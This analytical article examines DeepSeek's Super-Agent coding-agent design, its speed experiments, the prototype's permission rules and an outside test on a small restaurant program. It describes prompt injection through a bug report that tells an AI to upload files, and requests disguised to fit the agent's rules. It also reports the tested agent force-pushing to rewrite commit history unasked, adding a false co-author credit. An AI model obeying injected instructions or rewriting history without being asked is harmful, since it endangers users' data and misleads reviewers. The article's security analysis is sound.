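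Lack of progress is also harder to detect than a missed timer. Twenty runs of the same test may be a pointless loop or a sensible way to investigate an intermittent fault. If the Watchdog steps in too early, it throws away good work, but if it waits too long, a stuck Worker can waste tokens overnight. It is harder still to tell whether a job has gone in the wrong direction, because that depends on what the developer wanted. If the Watchdog uses a language model to judge this, it can misinterpret the task just as the Worker did.

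A Watchdog that monitors tasks also can't detect requests that never became tasks, such as those the prototype lost in 雷峰网's test. Catching them would require comparing what people posted on GitHub with what entered the system.

### What the team leaves open

According to 雷峰网, the design article ends with four open questions: how to scale the Router, how people can step in once they no longer see sessions, where the boundaries between instances lie, and how to protect security and privacy.

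李 reports that one Router session is still enough at DeepSeek, which the team attributes to subscriptions, chain of recall and batching. Subscriptions and chain of recall might also reduce the memory loss that comes with splitting the Router. If one Router session covers the chat and another covers GitHub, and both can read the same database, the chat session could trace the original complaint to the Worker and then to the pull request, where it would find the developer's change of plan. The model would still have to decide to look before it answered, and it would have little reason to if its context window already held a plausible answer.

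Early action makes it harder for people to step in. A developer who knows about a job can redirect or stop it with a comment, but under the silent policy, everyone in the chat may be unaware of the job. A colleague who plans to delete the receipt template the next day could have saved the Worker the effort if anyone had mentioned the job.

If several Super-Agents worked alongside each other, each would have its own Router and memory. If the restaurant company's payments team ran a second instance that followed the same chat, both instances could respond to the complaint about receipts and open separate pull requests. Their Workers would share no Thread on GitHub, and neither Router would have a record of the other's assignments. A single instance for the whole company would avoid the duplication, but it would also put every department's conversations in one memory.

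That memory is a privacy problem even within one team. The Router receives information from chats, email and GitHub and replies in all of them, so a remark from a private conversation about a customer could end up in the description of a public pull request. The append-only log may also retain a message that its author has deleted from the chat.

The first filter can restrict whose messages the agent considers, but an approved colleague may paste in text by someone else. A customer's bug report, for example, could contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to upload a folder's contents. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A Worker has a full set of tools and possibly a connection to somebody's laptop, so it could do real damage if its model followed the instruction. Acting early increases the risk, since the agent may start work on the report before any person has read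 it.

Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, lists different concerns for teams that build and run software: permissions, the security of the automated steps that test and release code, observability (the ability to see what a system is doing) and the verification of code. Most of these overlap with DeepSeek's questions about security and hidden sessions, but verification does not. DeepSeek's four questions concern how to run and supervise the agent, while Smith also asks how a team can tell that the agent's code is correct. In the receipt example, the developer checked this by reading the pull request and saw that the fix was in the wrong place.

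## DeepSeek's own experiments on speed and cost

DeepSeek describes its own experiments on the design in the seventh part of the article. The team measured how quickly the system finishes a set of tasks, how many decisions the Router makes, and how much text the models process. It tested the system on a synthetic load, with made-up events instead of ones from a working team's chats and repository, and simplified the environment. 李, who reported the main figures the next morning, treats them as a preliminary reference and not as conclusions about a finished product.

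### What DeepSeek compared

One experiment compared Super-Agent with a single session that had a tool for starting subagents. This is a stronger baseline than a bare loop, because the session can delegate work to subagents and keep their files and test output out of its own context window. But the two systems differ in several ways, including subscriptions and batching, so a faster result doesn't show which feature caused it.

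In another experiment, an ablation, the team removed only the subscriptions. This gives a clearer answer than the comparison with a single session, but to a narrower question. The team also measured the effect of batching on the Router (section 7.2 of the design article).

李 reports the results but not the number of tasks, their arrival pattern, the models each system used, the number of runs, or any score for the quality of the finished work. The arrival pattern matters most for speed. If all the tasks arrive at once, a system that works in parallel has a large advantage. If one arrives every half hour and takes twelve minutes, no queue forms, so the advantage nearly disappears. The number of runs matters because an agent may take a different route each time it attempts the same task, so a single good result may be luck.

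### Completion times

Super-Agent finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes (the median) and 95% of them within 15.7 minutes (the 95th percentile). Engineers report the 95th percentile alongside the median because a system can be fast on most requests and still leave a few people waiting for hours.

李 describes these times as significantly better than the single session's, but does not give the single session's times, so the size of the advantage is unclear from that account.

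Super-Agent's two figures are only 3.3 minutes apart, as one would expect if hardly any task had to wait for another. Suppose ten tasks arrive at nine o'clock and each takes twelve minutes. A single loop finishes the first at 9:12 and the last at 11:00, with a median time from arrival to completion of 66 minutes. Ten Workers finish all of them at about 9:12. A session with subagents falls in between, depending on whether it can start several subagents together or has to wait for each one to return.

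The made-up tasks may also have been alike, and the narrow spread in completion times probably reflects that similarity as well as how well the system distributed the work. Real programming jobs vary a great deal. Someone can correct the time format on a receipt in minutes, while redesigning the payment system takes weeks, and no scheduler can make those take similar amounts of time. A team with a mixed workload shouldn't expect 95% of its jobs to finish within 15 minutes.

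The measured times also depend on when timing started. A person's wait begins when they send their message, so it includes the time the Router takes to read it and assign a Worker. Times measured from the assignment would leave out any delay at the Router, the one place where all new requests have to queue.

### What subscriptions save

Without subscriptions, every later comment on a job has to pass through the Router. In DeepSeek's ablation, this raised Router decisions by about 30%, and cached tokens read rose from 23.23 million to 31.77 million.

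Cached tokens are text that the model has processed before. For each token it reads, a model computes intermediate results, and the machine that runs the model can store them. When the next input begins with the same text, the machine reuses the stored results and processes only the new part. (This is separate from the team's idea of managing the context window like a cache, which concerns what text to show the model in the first place.)

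Agents reuse text heavily because each step adds a little to a long history. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, notes that the cached share of the input approaches 100% as a conversation grows. The firm built AgentX, a benchmark based on recordings of real programming sessions. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running models, reports that the median input in these sessions is 142,000 tokens, the median output is 444, and more than 96% of the input comes from the cache.

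The extra 8.54 million tokens are cached, so they cost less than the same number of new tokens would. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million, they would cost about 85 cents.

With subscriptions, the Router made almost a quarter fewer decisions and did a little over a quarter less cached reading than without them. This is a useful reduction, but how much another team would benefit depends on how often people comment on jobs that are already under way. A pull request with twenty review comments needs one assignment, and subscriptions can deliver all twenty comments directly. Subscriptions don't help with a bug that nobody discusses. DeepSeek made up the events in its experiment, so it also set the ratio of comments to jobs.

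Cached reading rose by 37%, somewhat more than the number of decisions. Some difference is natural, because each additional decision lengthens the history that the Router rereads later. If each call adds *g* tokens and the model rereads everything before it, *N* calls read about *gN*²/2 tokens in total, so 30% more calls would mean 69% more reading. The measured rise is much smaller, probably in part because some of every input, such as the Router's instructions, stays the same length. Batching is another likely reason, since the Router rereads its history only once for all the events that share a call.

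### Batching in numbers

Batching, in which the Router handles all waiting events in one model call, reduced the time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let *F* be the fixed time that a call takes however many events it contains, *E* the extra time for each event, and *n* the number of events. The time per decision is then

*t* = (*F* + *nE*) / *n* = *F*/*n* + *E*.

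The events share the fixed time, so that part shrinks as the batch grows, while the extra time per event stays. With an invented fixed time of 6 seconds and 0.4 seconds per event, the formula happens to give both of DeepSeek's figures:

| Events in the call | Length of the call | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 s | 6.4 s |
| 5 | 8.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 20 | 14.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 50 | 26.0 s | 0.52 s |

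Other values fit equally well. If 6.4 seconds is the time for a single event, reaching 1.6 seconds would require batches of nine with one extra second per event, or batches of four with no extra time per event. The two published figures aren't enough to determine which case is right, but the cases imply very different limits. The time per decision can't fall below *E*, so the Router can handle at most 150 events a minute if each adds 0.4 seconds, and at most 60 if each adds one second.

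Below that limit, the batch size adjusts to the rate of incoming events. In the example, a Router without batching can handle about nine events a minute, and at any higher rate the backlog would keep growing. With batching, 37 or 38 events a minute lead to batches of about five, because roughly five new events arrive during each eight-second call.

People wait longer than the time per decision, because everyone in a batch of five waits for the whole 8-second call. Someone whose message arrives just after a call has begun must also wait for that call to finish, so their answer takes up to 16 seconds, more than twice as long as on a quiet day. This is still much faster than having the Router handle the five messages one at a time, which would make the last person wait 32 seconds.

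DeepSeek's figures also measure only speed, and 李 reports no error rates for large batches. Suppose the Router handles 99% of events correctly when they arrive one at a time and 95% when they arrive in batches of twenty. A batch of twenty would then contain one mistake on average, but the formula would reflect only the gain in speed.

Workers' calls also have long inputs and short outputs, but Workers can't gain from batching in the same way because each needs the result of one test to choose the next edit. The fall from 6.4 seconds to 1.6 therefore speeds up assignments and replies, which take seconds, but has little direct effect on the twelve minutes a typical task took.

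### The price in tokens

According to 字母AI's article *详解Super Agent*, DeepSeek acknowledges that a design with several sessions uses more tokens. 李 likewise says the design uses more tokens in return for speed and steadiness. Neither source gives total token counts for both Super-Agent and the single session, so readers can't calculate how many extra tokens Super-Agent used for each minute it saved. The 23.23 million tokens reported in the subscription experiment aren't a total, because that figure counts only tokens read from the cache.

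The extra tokens probably come from several sources. The Router reads an event, and then the Worker reads it again. Each Worker needs its own instructions and tool descriptions, and two Workers on related bugs may both read the same source files. The Workers also write reports that a single session wouldn't need.

Separate sessions also save tokens, which makes the net cost hard to guess. Suppose ten tasks each take 40 steps, and every step adds 2,000 tokens. A single session that did all ten and kept its whole history would read about 160 million tokens, because during the last task it would reread the previous nine at every step. Ten Workers with one task each would read about 16 million in total. In practice, a harness would shorten the single session's history long before then, and subagents would keep much of the material out of it. The system DeepSeek compared with Super-Agent had subagents,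 which probably explains how it could use fewer tokens.

A short experiment can also miss the cost of waiting. Providers eventually delete stored results, and the model then has to process the whole history again at full price. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington project, estimated this cost from records of people using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The recorded use cost $90,888. If the stored results had survived every pause before a person's next message, it would have cost $76,556, or 15.8% less. The project describes the saving as an upper bound.

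Super-Agent's Workers are especially likely to wait. A Worker may open a pull request on Friday afternoon and receive the first review comment on Monday. The comment goes to that Worker because it has the full history, but by then the provider may have deleted the stored results. The Worker's first step after the weekend could therefore cost far more than its last step before it. This added cost would hardly show up in an experiment where most tasks end within 15 minutes.

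The amounts of money may still be small. The model calls in 雷峰网's outside test cost 3.99 yuan, less than a US dollar. The extra tokens are worth buying for a company if somebody is waiting for the result, but much less so if nobody will look at the agent's overnight pull requests until morning.

### Speed and success

The main objection to these experiments is that they only test scheduling. They measure how quickly tasks move through the system, not whether the agent can solve hard programming problems or whether anyone would merge its code.

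The team can reasonably reply that fairly easy tasks could test the scheduling, which is the new part of the design. A Worker is an ordinary programming agent, so its success on a hard problem should depend mostly on its model.

The team also justifies separate Workers by saying that mixing the details of several tasks makes the results worse, but completion times don't measure the quality of results. They can even hide a failure of the design, because when two Workers fix the same bug, the duplicated work counts as two tasks finished quickly.

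Comparing harnesses by speed alone can hide differences in how many tasks they complete. Composio, which sells software that connects agents to other programs, tested eight harnesses with the same model for *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash*. Claude Code had the shortest median time, 122.7 seconds, and a harness called Pi had a median of 132.2 seconds. The blog post *Pi agent is just better* reports that Pi completed 20 of the 30 tasks and Claude Code 16, a difference that could be due to chance.

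Using more tokens did not bring more success there either. Composio found that Prime Agent used an average of 1.4 million tokens per task, two and a half times as many as Pi, but passed only 14 or 15 tasks. The company warns that harnesses count tokens differently, so the ratio is approximate. Cost per successful task is a more useful measure because it includes the cost of failures. In the post, it was $0.028 for Pi and $0.195 for Claude Code. A similar figure for Super-Agent and the single session would show whether the additional tokens led to more finished work or only made it finish sooner.

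The team's argument for the design starts from human attention, but none of the results that 李 reports measures it. DeepSeek would have to time the developers as well as the agents to find out whether a developer who gets ten pull requests in sixteen minutes spends less time than before managing sessions, or spends just as much time working out what the ten Workers did.

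## What the published code does, and whose orders it accepts

The published code mainly takes in requests, assigns them to Workers and returns the results. Developers can't use it to repeat DeepSeek's experiments, because it comes without the tools for running them. It also lacks a cloud component. 雷峰网, which read the source code module by module, noted both omissions and considered them reasonable for a research prototype.

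DeepSeek documents the prototype in a README (the introductory page of a code repository), a user manual and a short statement of philosophy. Much of this material covers when the agent may act, which matters more for software that reads a team's conversations than for an assistant that only responds to prompts in its own window.

### From request to reply

A team sets up the prototype for one GitHub repository and can also connect it to Feishu. The software collects new notifications from GitHub once a minute, so if a developer mentions the agent under the issue about receipts, it may take up to a minute to receive the message.

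The software then turns the request into a work item, which 雷峰网 calls a Ticket and compares to the slip that hangs above the stoves in a restaurant kitchen. The Router, called the "main session" in the code, hands the Ticket to a Worker, which gets a new session and its own working directory.

A separate directory keeps each Worker's files apart from the others', just as a separate session keeps the model's context apart. If two Workers shared one folder, one might be correcting the time on receipts while the other changed the order of the kitchen queue. The first might run the tests halfway through the other's edit and see failures unrelated to receipts. Its pull request could also include lines the other Worker had written. When each Worker has its own copy, their changes are combined only when someone merges them, and GitHub reports a conflict if both have edited the same lines.

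Replies go to the original conversation, so a developer who asked in Feishu doesn't have to look for the answer on GitHub. The web panel lets a team with fifteen open issues check one list instead of fifteen pages.

### How much of the design is in the code

李 divides the design into five modules: the two layers, the response to events, interaction with people through several channels, the separation of computing from stored records, and the external Watchdog. The prototype contains most of the first three and little of the other two. The table combines 雷峰网's reading of the source with what DeepSeek has said about its harness.

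| Part of the design | In the published prototype |
|---|---|
| Router above separate Workers | Present, with a single Router |
| Filtering by fixed rules, then by a model | Present |
| Subscriptions that take later events to a Worker | Present |
| Several channels | GitHub, with Feishu as an option |
| Slow tools running in the background | Built into DeepSeek Harness, but off by default |
| Separation of the model's loop from its stored records | Missing |
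| Permanent presence on the user's own device | Missing |
| Watchdog that judges whether a task is progressing | Missing |

The three missing parts are all meant to provide persistence, the agent's ability to stay online and recover from faults. Smith calls the prototype "an always-on system", but the phrase describes the design better than the code.

The prototype can run day and night if somebody keeps its machine running, and it has a database of what it has read. It has no cloud component to continue the work elsewhere if the machine fails, and no Watchdog to detect a stuck Worker.

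The prototype is also narrower than the design. In the article's design, emails and calendar reminders are among the events that can start work, while the prototype takes development requests from GitHub and Feishu. The team thinks a personal assistant could share the same architecture, but the prototype is far from being one. Because it has one Router and one instance, 雷峰网 found nothing in it that could test two of the article's open questions, how to scale the Router and where to draw the boundaries between instances.

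The prototype's Router has Bash, which is more than the article recommends. Bash could be convenient for quick checks, such as listing the open pull requests. But the Router reads messages from every channel, so it could also run a harmful command that someone has hidden in a message.

### Whose requests count

DeepSeek has a rule to take as little human attention as possible "and give as much value as ...". 字母榜 contrasts this with older internet products, whose makers usually wanted people to open them more often. It adds that a good agent shouldn't turn twenty group messages into twenty notifications for someone to confirm one by one.

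According to Constantin, DeepSeek applies the same concern to the agent's authority in the philosophy document, which allows the agent to act only when someone asks or one of the team's own rules permits it. People usually limit an agent's authority to prevent damage, but DeepSeek also does so to prevent harmless pull requests that nobody wanted, because somebody has to read and close them.

According to Pogorelec, in the prototype the team lists the users who may request work, and any of them can start a job by mentioning the agent. The team can also open a particular chat or area of GitHub so that anyone there can request work in the same way without being on the list.

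Opening a chat saves the team from updating a list whenever a colleague joins, but it also lets whoever controls the chat's membership decide who can give the agent jobs. In the restaurant company, the manager might add a supplier to the staff chat to discuss a delivery, and the supplier could then give the agent programming jobs. The risk is greater on GitHub, where anyone with an account can usually comment on a public repository's issues. If a team opened those issues, strangers could start jobs at the team's expense.

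Written rules cover work that no one has explicitly requested. For example, a team might write that the agent should investigate any fault reported in the developers' chat, or any failure that the test bot posts overnight. A rule can also let the agent act on follow-ups from people who aren't on the list. If a developer has asked for a fix to the receipts and an unlisted cashier adds, "The refund slips are wrong too," the rule can allow the agent to fix the slips as well.

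字母榜 compares writing such rules to managing a new employee. At first the employee submits a plan before each job, then gains more freedom after showing they understand the work. The employer still has to say beforehand which results need approval and when the employee should stop and ask. The comparison is useful, but a new employee will often ask what an ambiguous rule means, so whoever writes rules for the agent has to anticipate more odd cases than an employer does.

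### Why a message can't change the rules

If a team wrote its list of approved users into the model's instructions, a persuasive message might override the list, because the model would process both as parts of the same text. For instance, someone could write, "I'm the new head of payments, and the old list no longer applies."

In the prototype, the host, the ordinary software in which the model runs, enforces the lists and rules outside the model. A message, comment or quoted document therefore can't expand what the agent may do, as Pogorelec explains. The host compares the sender's account with a list, so what the sender claims to be doesn't affect the result.

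This protection determines who can give the agent work and what the team's rules permit, but it doesn't rule out prompt injection once a permitted job has begun. An instruction hidden in a customer's report gives the Worker no new powers, but the model might still follow it using the powers the Worker already has.

Someone could also exploit written rules without changing them, because a language model has to judge whether a message fits them. A person who knows that the agent investigates reported faults could present a request for an unwanted change as a fault report. The model would then apply the rule to a request that the team never meant to allow.

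A team can limit the harm by giving the agent few permissions. 雷峰网 registered a separate GitHub account for it and ran it under its own ordinary user account on the computer. A Worker that went wrong there could have accessed less than one running under a developer's account.

### Recording before acting

By default, the agent accepts only explicit requests. The software assesses other messages, which are those not addressed to the agent, those from bots and follow-ups from unlisted people, and records the ones the agent would have accepted. DeepSeek advises teams to review these records before they switch to auto mode, in which the agent acts on such messages.

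| Event | Default mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user mentions the agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| Anyone in an opened chat mentions the agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| A complaint to colleagues fits a team rule | Records only | Accepts |
| A bot's message fits a team rule | Records only | Accepts |
| An unlisted person's follow-up fits a team rule | Records only | Accepts |

Engineers often introduce automated decisions this way, running the new system alongside the people who still do the work and comparing the results before it can affect anything. In the receipt example, if a developer complains to colleagues that receipts are printing 9:5 again, the default prototype might record this as a job it would have taken, while a person fixes the bug as usual. At the end of the week, the team can check whether they would have wanted the agent to take the job.

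The more records the team reads, the more it learns. If one in ten of the agent's decisions to accept were wrong, a team that read ten records would have a 35% chance of finding no mistake (0.9¹⁰). With thirty records, the chance falls to about 4%. A small team may need weeks to collect that many, so a team that switches to auto after a few good days may have seen no mistakes only by chance.

The records also lack some information that matters for auto mode. They list only what the agent would have accepted, so someone has to reread the chat to find the bug reports it would have ignored. No Worker starts on a recorded message, so the team can judge whether the agent picks suitable jobs but not whether it would have finished them well.

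Checking the records takes time from the people whose attention the agent is meant to save. DeepSeek's default has them spend that time at the start, which is sensible for software that a whole team will have to use, because reading thirty short records is quicker than reviewing thirty unwanted pull requests.

### What the headlines described

The default mode contradicts Bloomberg's statement that the released agent can offer solutions unasked. Other reports described the release similarly. Smith wrote that the prototype can start bug fixes without direct prompting, and Pal (2026), in *DeepSeek wants to steal Claude Code and Codex's lunch*, described an agent that "does not wait around".

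DeepSeek's internal instance makes the unrequested fixes. Loupia (2026) was more careful in *Plus besoin de solliciter l'IA à chaque étape*, placing these fixes "chez DeepSeek" (at the company itself) and mentioning the free prototype in a separate sentence.

By default, the prototype waits for someone to ask. It also has an auto mode, in which it can start work on a message that doesn't mention it, so Bloomberg and Smith were not entirely wrong to write that the agent "can" do this. But to get the behaviour in the headlines, a team has to connect Feishu, write a rule that covers the complaint, and switch to auto mode.

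### Who merges the changes

GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a feature called auto-merge, which someone can enable while a pull request is still waiting for approval. GitHub then merges the change once all the required reviews and automatic checks are complete.

By default, the agent doesn't enable auto-merge under its own account. If it did, the project's history would show that account both proposing and merging the change, so a developer who later traced a fault to the merge would find no person's name on it.

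A team can change this in a prompt called "Delivery requirements", where it can name another account for merging. Pogorelec notes that the host adds no merge logic. The merging rule is weaker than the rules on who can request work, because a program checks the lists of approved users, but a language model has to read and follow the delivery prompt. If the model misunderstood the prompt and enabled auto-merge, the host would have no rule to stop it.

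The repository's settings are a firmer safeguard. If the team requires human review, GitHub will hold the change until someone approves it, regardless of what the agent has enabled. If the team requires only automatic tests, a change may reach the main code unread. For example, a fix that adds the missing zero in the receipt template would pass a test of receipts but leave the refund slips wrong. Naming a colleague's account in the prompt wouldn't prevent this either, since the history would show the colleague's name even if they had never opened the page.

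### Agents helped write the code

DeepSeek warns that coding agents did much of the engineering on the prototype and that bugs may remain. The agents' role fits the team's account of how the software grew out of its daily work, and is some evidence that the developers use the kind of tool they describe. The warning also gives other teams a reason to examine the code before connecting it to an important repository.

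The code that decides whose requests count needs the most attention. A bug in the check on approved users could let the wrong person give orders while the team's written rules still looked correct, whereas a bug that spoils the layout of a reply is a visible nuisance. 雷峰网 tested the prototype and reported clear gaps in its permission controls.

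## An outside test on a small project

雷峰网 (Leiphone), a Chinese technology publication, installed the prototype, connected it to a small program and gave it tasks. Its account appeared on 11 November 2026, eleven days after the release, and again on 1 December.

DeepSeek's simulation, which had about 300 messages and about 20 requests for work, did not assess code quality, as 钱 and colleagues note. 雷峰网 used the real GitHub and checked whether the fixes worked. It also considered two questions the design article left open: how people can step in once sessions are hidden, and how to protect security and privacy.

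### The restaurant program

The test project, kitchen-order, was a small ordering program in a private GitHub repository. It had six modules (separate parts of the code) and 12 automatic tests, and it didn't depend on any outside software packages. The reporter planted five bugs:

- Order totals were off by a tiny fraction. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 can get 0.30000000000000004.
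- The stock of an ingredient could fall below zero.
- Dishes left the kitchen in reverse order.
- Times on receipts lacked their leading zeros.
- A search for a dish failed if the capital letters didn't match.

Programmers know all five types of bug well, and the reporter could fix each by changing a single file.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran the Workers and the lighter V4.1-Flash ran the Router, as the design article recommends. The reporter judged the results with acceptance tests, which check whether a program does what someone asked for, and kept them outside the repository, where the Workers couldn't see them. A model that can read a test may write code that satisfies only that test. If the test checked only 9:05, for instance, a Worker could make the program print that time correctly and still print 10:07 as 10:7.

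### Five requests and no answer

The reporter posted five issues within six seconds, one for each bug, and mentioned the agent in all of them. Three minutes later, the agent had not acknowledged any of them, the web panel showed that no Worker had started, and the software had reported no error.

GitHub had delivered all five notifications to the agent's account, and the prototype's database showed that the software had read the five issues. The reporter then checked the source code and traced the cause to the way the software collects notifications.

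The prototype checks GitHub every 60 seconds. To avoid handling old issues again, it accepts an issue only if someone created it after the previous check began. But GitHub doesn't produce the notification at the moment someone posts the issue. It takes about 20 seconds (22 in this test), and a check can fall in between. Here is what happens to an issue that a developer posts 45 seconds after a check:

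| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The prototype checks GitHub |
| 45 | The developer posts the issue |
| 60 | The prototype checks again, but there is no notification yet |
| 65 | GitHub produces the notification |
| 120 | The prototype finds the notification, sees that the issue dates from before second 60, and skips it as old |

An issue that the developer posts at second 30 gets through. Its notification appears at second 50, and the check at second 60 accepts it because it was posted after second 0. The prototype loses only issues posted in the last 20 seconds before a check. That is a third of every minute, so 雷峰网 estimates that about one issue in three disappears if people post at random moments. According to DeepSeek's documentation, new issues arrive at the next check.

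The reporter lost all five issues because they were so close together. The table compares a six-second burst with five issues that people post at unrelated times, for an assumed delay of exactly 20 seconds.

| Outcome | Five issues in six seconds | Five issues at unrelated times |
|---|---|---|
| All arrive | 57% | 13% |
| Some arrive | 20% | 86% |
| None arrive | 23% | 0.4% |

Losing all the issues was therefore only moderately bad luck. The figures also count against 雷峰网's advice not to post too many issues in a row. The prototype loses the same number on average either way, but spreading the issues out makes it much more likely to lose at least one, and one missing answer among five is harder to notice than no answers at all.

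Its other advice, to look for an acknowledgement after a minute and add a comment if there isn't one, is more useful, but a minute is slightly too short. When the reporter later posted reminders, the first acknowledgement took about 83 seconds. The reminders went out just after a check, so they had to wait almost a full minute for the next one. That makes 83 seconds probably close to the longest wait for any request that arrives, at least while the Router isn't busy. Two minutes without an acknowledgement would be a fairly reliable sign that the prototype has lost a request.

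The fault is easy to repair, but 雷峰网 argues that for an assistant meant to always be present, losing a request is worse than being slow, because nobody knows about the loss. DeepSeek's simulation could easily have missed the fault, because GitHub's delay never occurs if made-up events go straight into the system.

### Users had already found the fault

Two users had reported the problem before 雷峰网 published its test. The first filed report number 11700 on 31 October, the day of the release. It describes two defects, including that messages get lost when the notification of a mention arrives late. The same user put a fix in a fork, a personal copy of the repository that can be edited without changing the original. Another user independently reproduced the problem on 2 November.

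The second report, number 11970, followed on 3 November and identified the same cause that the reporter found. The function readNotified compares an issue's creation time with a cursor, which marks how far the software has already read. The report's author supplied a patch that moves the cursor back five minutes. In the example, the check at second 120 would then accept anything created in the five minutes before second 60, including the issue from second 45.

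Reading further back means that the same issue can now qualify at five or six checks in a row, so without a safeguard, a developer who reported one bug might get several Workers. The patch therefore uses the Trigger's ID to recognise events that the software has already handled. It also includes a regression test, which automatically recreates the old fault so that programmers will notice if a later change brings it back. A notification more than six minutes late would still get lost, but the delay in this test was far shorter. Someone else reproduced the fault on 5 November.

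According to the version of the article dated 1 December, a month after the first report, only other users had replied to the two reports, not DeepSeek. The code is only a research prototype, so DeepSeek broke no promise by not responding. But a team that installs the original code also gets the fault, and has to find and apply a third-party patch. DeepSeek's internal instance runs different code from the public version, so it is unknown whether it ever had the same fault.

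### Five jobs at once

The reporter then posted a reminder under each issue, mentioning the agent again. This time the reporter waited until just after a check, so that the notifications would appear well before the next one. All five requests arrived, and the panel showed five Workers running at the same time. The last reply, saying that a pull request was ready to merge, came 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last reminder.

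More than a third of that time passed before the first acknowledgement. The repairs took a little over two minutes, so for jobs this small, checking GitHub more often would save nearly as much time as a faster model.

All five fixes passed the hidden acceptance tests, and none broke the program's existing tests. Each pull request changed only the file with the bug and the matching test file. The agent posted each reply once, under the right issue.

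The clean pull requests are as welcome as the correct fixes because they are easier to review. A reviewer who asked for a leading zero on receipts has only a few lines to read if the Worker changes nothing else, but would also have to check any other files it tidied up.

The replies give some support to the team's claim that a lighter model is good enough for the Router, which hands out work. V4.1-Flash kept five simultaneous jobs apart. But the task was easy. Each issue described a separate bug in a separate file, so the right decision was always to start a new Worker. The Router never had to recognise that two issues belonged together, and the Workers had little opportunity to interfere with each other. A harder test would be to plant one bug that causes two symptoms, report each symptom as a separate issue, and check whether two Workers both fix the bug.

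A tester who plants a bug knows exactly what the program should do and can write a test that clearly passes or fails. With a bug from a real project, people may disagree about the correct behaviour. But planted bugs leave out much of a programmer's usual work. Real bug reports are often vague or wrong about the cause, and developers may spend most of a day finding out when a fault occurs. The program also had only six modules, so a Worker could read much of the code before starting. The test therefore revealed little about the parts of the design that decide what to put in the context window.

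Five successes are also too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that could solve only 55% of such jobs would solve all five about one time in twenty. The lost requests are more informative to a user, even though they came from the same small project, because the reporter traced them to a rule in the published code that affects large and small repositories in the same way.

雷峰网 didn't give the same five bugs to an ordinary agent, so its test can't show how much the two-layer structure contributed. A single session with the same model might well have fixed all five one after another, which would have taken ten minutes if each fix took two.

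DeepSeek did make a comparison of this kind. 钱 and colleagues give the single session's 95th percentile as 29.5 minutes, against 15.7 for Super-Agent. The single session could have started subagents, but under a neutral prompt it never did in five runs, so DeepSeek was in practice comparing many Workers with one session that did everything itself. A prompt that encouraged the session to delegate might have narrowed the gap.

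### Changing a job that is under way

雷峰网 next tried interfering with Workers in the middle of a job. In three trials, it changed the request, ordered the Worker to stop, and had a person add code to the Worker's unfinished changes. It compared these to a restaurant guest asking for no chilli after the dish has gone into the pan, a guest cancelling the dish, and the owner walking into the kitchen and adding a spoonful of something. In a fourth trial, the request itself was vague.

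The agent handled the changed request and the added code. The reporter's commit stayed intact on the branch, the separate line of changes from which the Worker made its pull request. A comment or a few lines of code was enough to correct the job. This matters for the design because developers who can't see the sessions must be able to make corrections from the places where they already work.

Less reassuringly, the reporter had written the change of plan as a comment under the pull request, and the agent treated it as a review comment. The prototype has a rule about crediting people for reviews, so the agent added a line to the description of each of its commits naming the reporter's account as co-author. Git, the software that records a project's history, treats a commit with a different description as a new commit, so the agent had to replace the commits already on GitHub, which programmers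 call a force push.

Developers are wary of force pushes because they can erase a colleague's work. This one did no harm because the branch held only the agent's own commits at that point. The agent also used a protected form of the command, which fails if the branch has changed since the agent last downloaded it. But this doesn't protect changes the agent has already downloaded. If the reporter had added code first and the agent had downloaded it, the command could have gone through and might have rewritten the reporter's commit.

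No one had told the agent to rewrite the branch's history. It did so because it applied a sensible rule about credit to a comment that the model had misclassified. The new history was also slightly false, since it listed a co-author who had only changed their mind about what they wanted. A developer who later looked there for someone to explain the code would have asked the wrong person.

### Stopping a job, and a vague request

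When the reporter told the agent to stop during a job, the work ended within 35 seconds. That is quick for software that checks GitHub only once a minute, and the delay probably depends on when the comment falls between checks. If stop orders wait for the same notifications as other comments, one posted just after a check could take more than a minute to arrive. A Worker that needs two minutes for a small fix may be finished by then.

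In another attempt, the order did come too late, after the agent had delivered its pull request. The agent closed its own record of the job but left the pull request open and didn't reply. 雷峰网 concedes that DeepSeek's documentation doesn't promise a reply to such an order, but considers prompt feedback important for users.

The missing reply is a bigger drawback in this prototype than it would be in more reliable software. The agent acknowledges new requests, so a user who sees no reply after two minutes can conclude that something has gone wrong. It does not acknowledge an order to stop, so silence may mean that the Worker has stopped, that it finished before the order arrived, or that the order never reached it. The user has to open the web panel to find out. In this case the open pull request was also misleading, because a colleague who did not know the job had been cancelled could have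 reviewed and merged it.

The agent says so little because DeepSeek wants to spare people's attention. But a one-line confirmation under the order to stop would go to the person who had just given the order and was probably waiting for an answer. Reading it would take a second or two, much less time than visiting the panel.

The reporter was most surprised that the agent asked no questions when given the vague request. Under DeepSeek's philosophy document, the agent should ask one specific question at a time. Under its prompt, subjective feedback about appearance doesn't authorise it to choose a visual format, and it should stop if nobody has settled the direction. The reporter therefore expected it to stop and ask.

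The host can't enforce this instruction, just as it can't enforce the rule on merging, so the model has to recognise when it applies. The model may miss that a request is vague, because it can nearly always find a plausible way to carry it out. If a manager asks for more modern-looking receipts, the model could reasonably choose a larger typeface or a new layout, and neither may be what the manager had in mind.

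The manager could answer a question in a few seconds. A wrong guess takes longer to deal with, because someone has to open the pull request, understand what the Worker did and explain why it isn't wanted. Here, too, the agent that asks fewer questions may take up more attention overall. This was a single trial, though, and the same model might ask a question if given a different request or a second attempt at this one.

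According to 雷峰网's summary of the intervention trials, the agent can take in changes but doesn't reply or ask questions. This partly answers the team's question about how people can step in at any time. People can redirect or stop a Worker without seeing its session, provided they know what they want and don't need to be told whether the intervention worked.

### Permissions and price

雷峰网 concluded that the prototype has clear gaps in permission control and human intervention. The permission gaps are a good reason to keep it away from repositories that hold customer data or passwords.

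The test conditions were fairly safe. The agent ran under its own accounts, and the repository was private, so only people the owner had invited could see it or comment on it.

The model calls cost 3.99 yuan. Even if all of that went to the five fixes, they averaged about 0.8 yuan each, well under 20 US cents. At that price, a company would hardly need to consider the computing cost when deciding whether to fix a bug.

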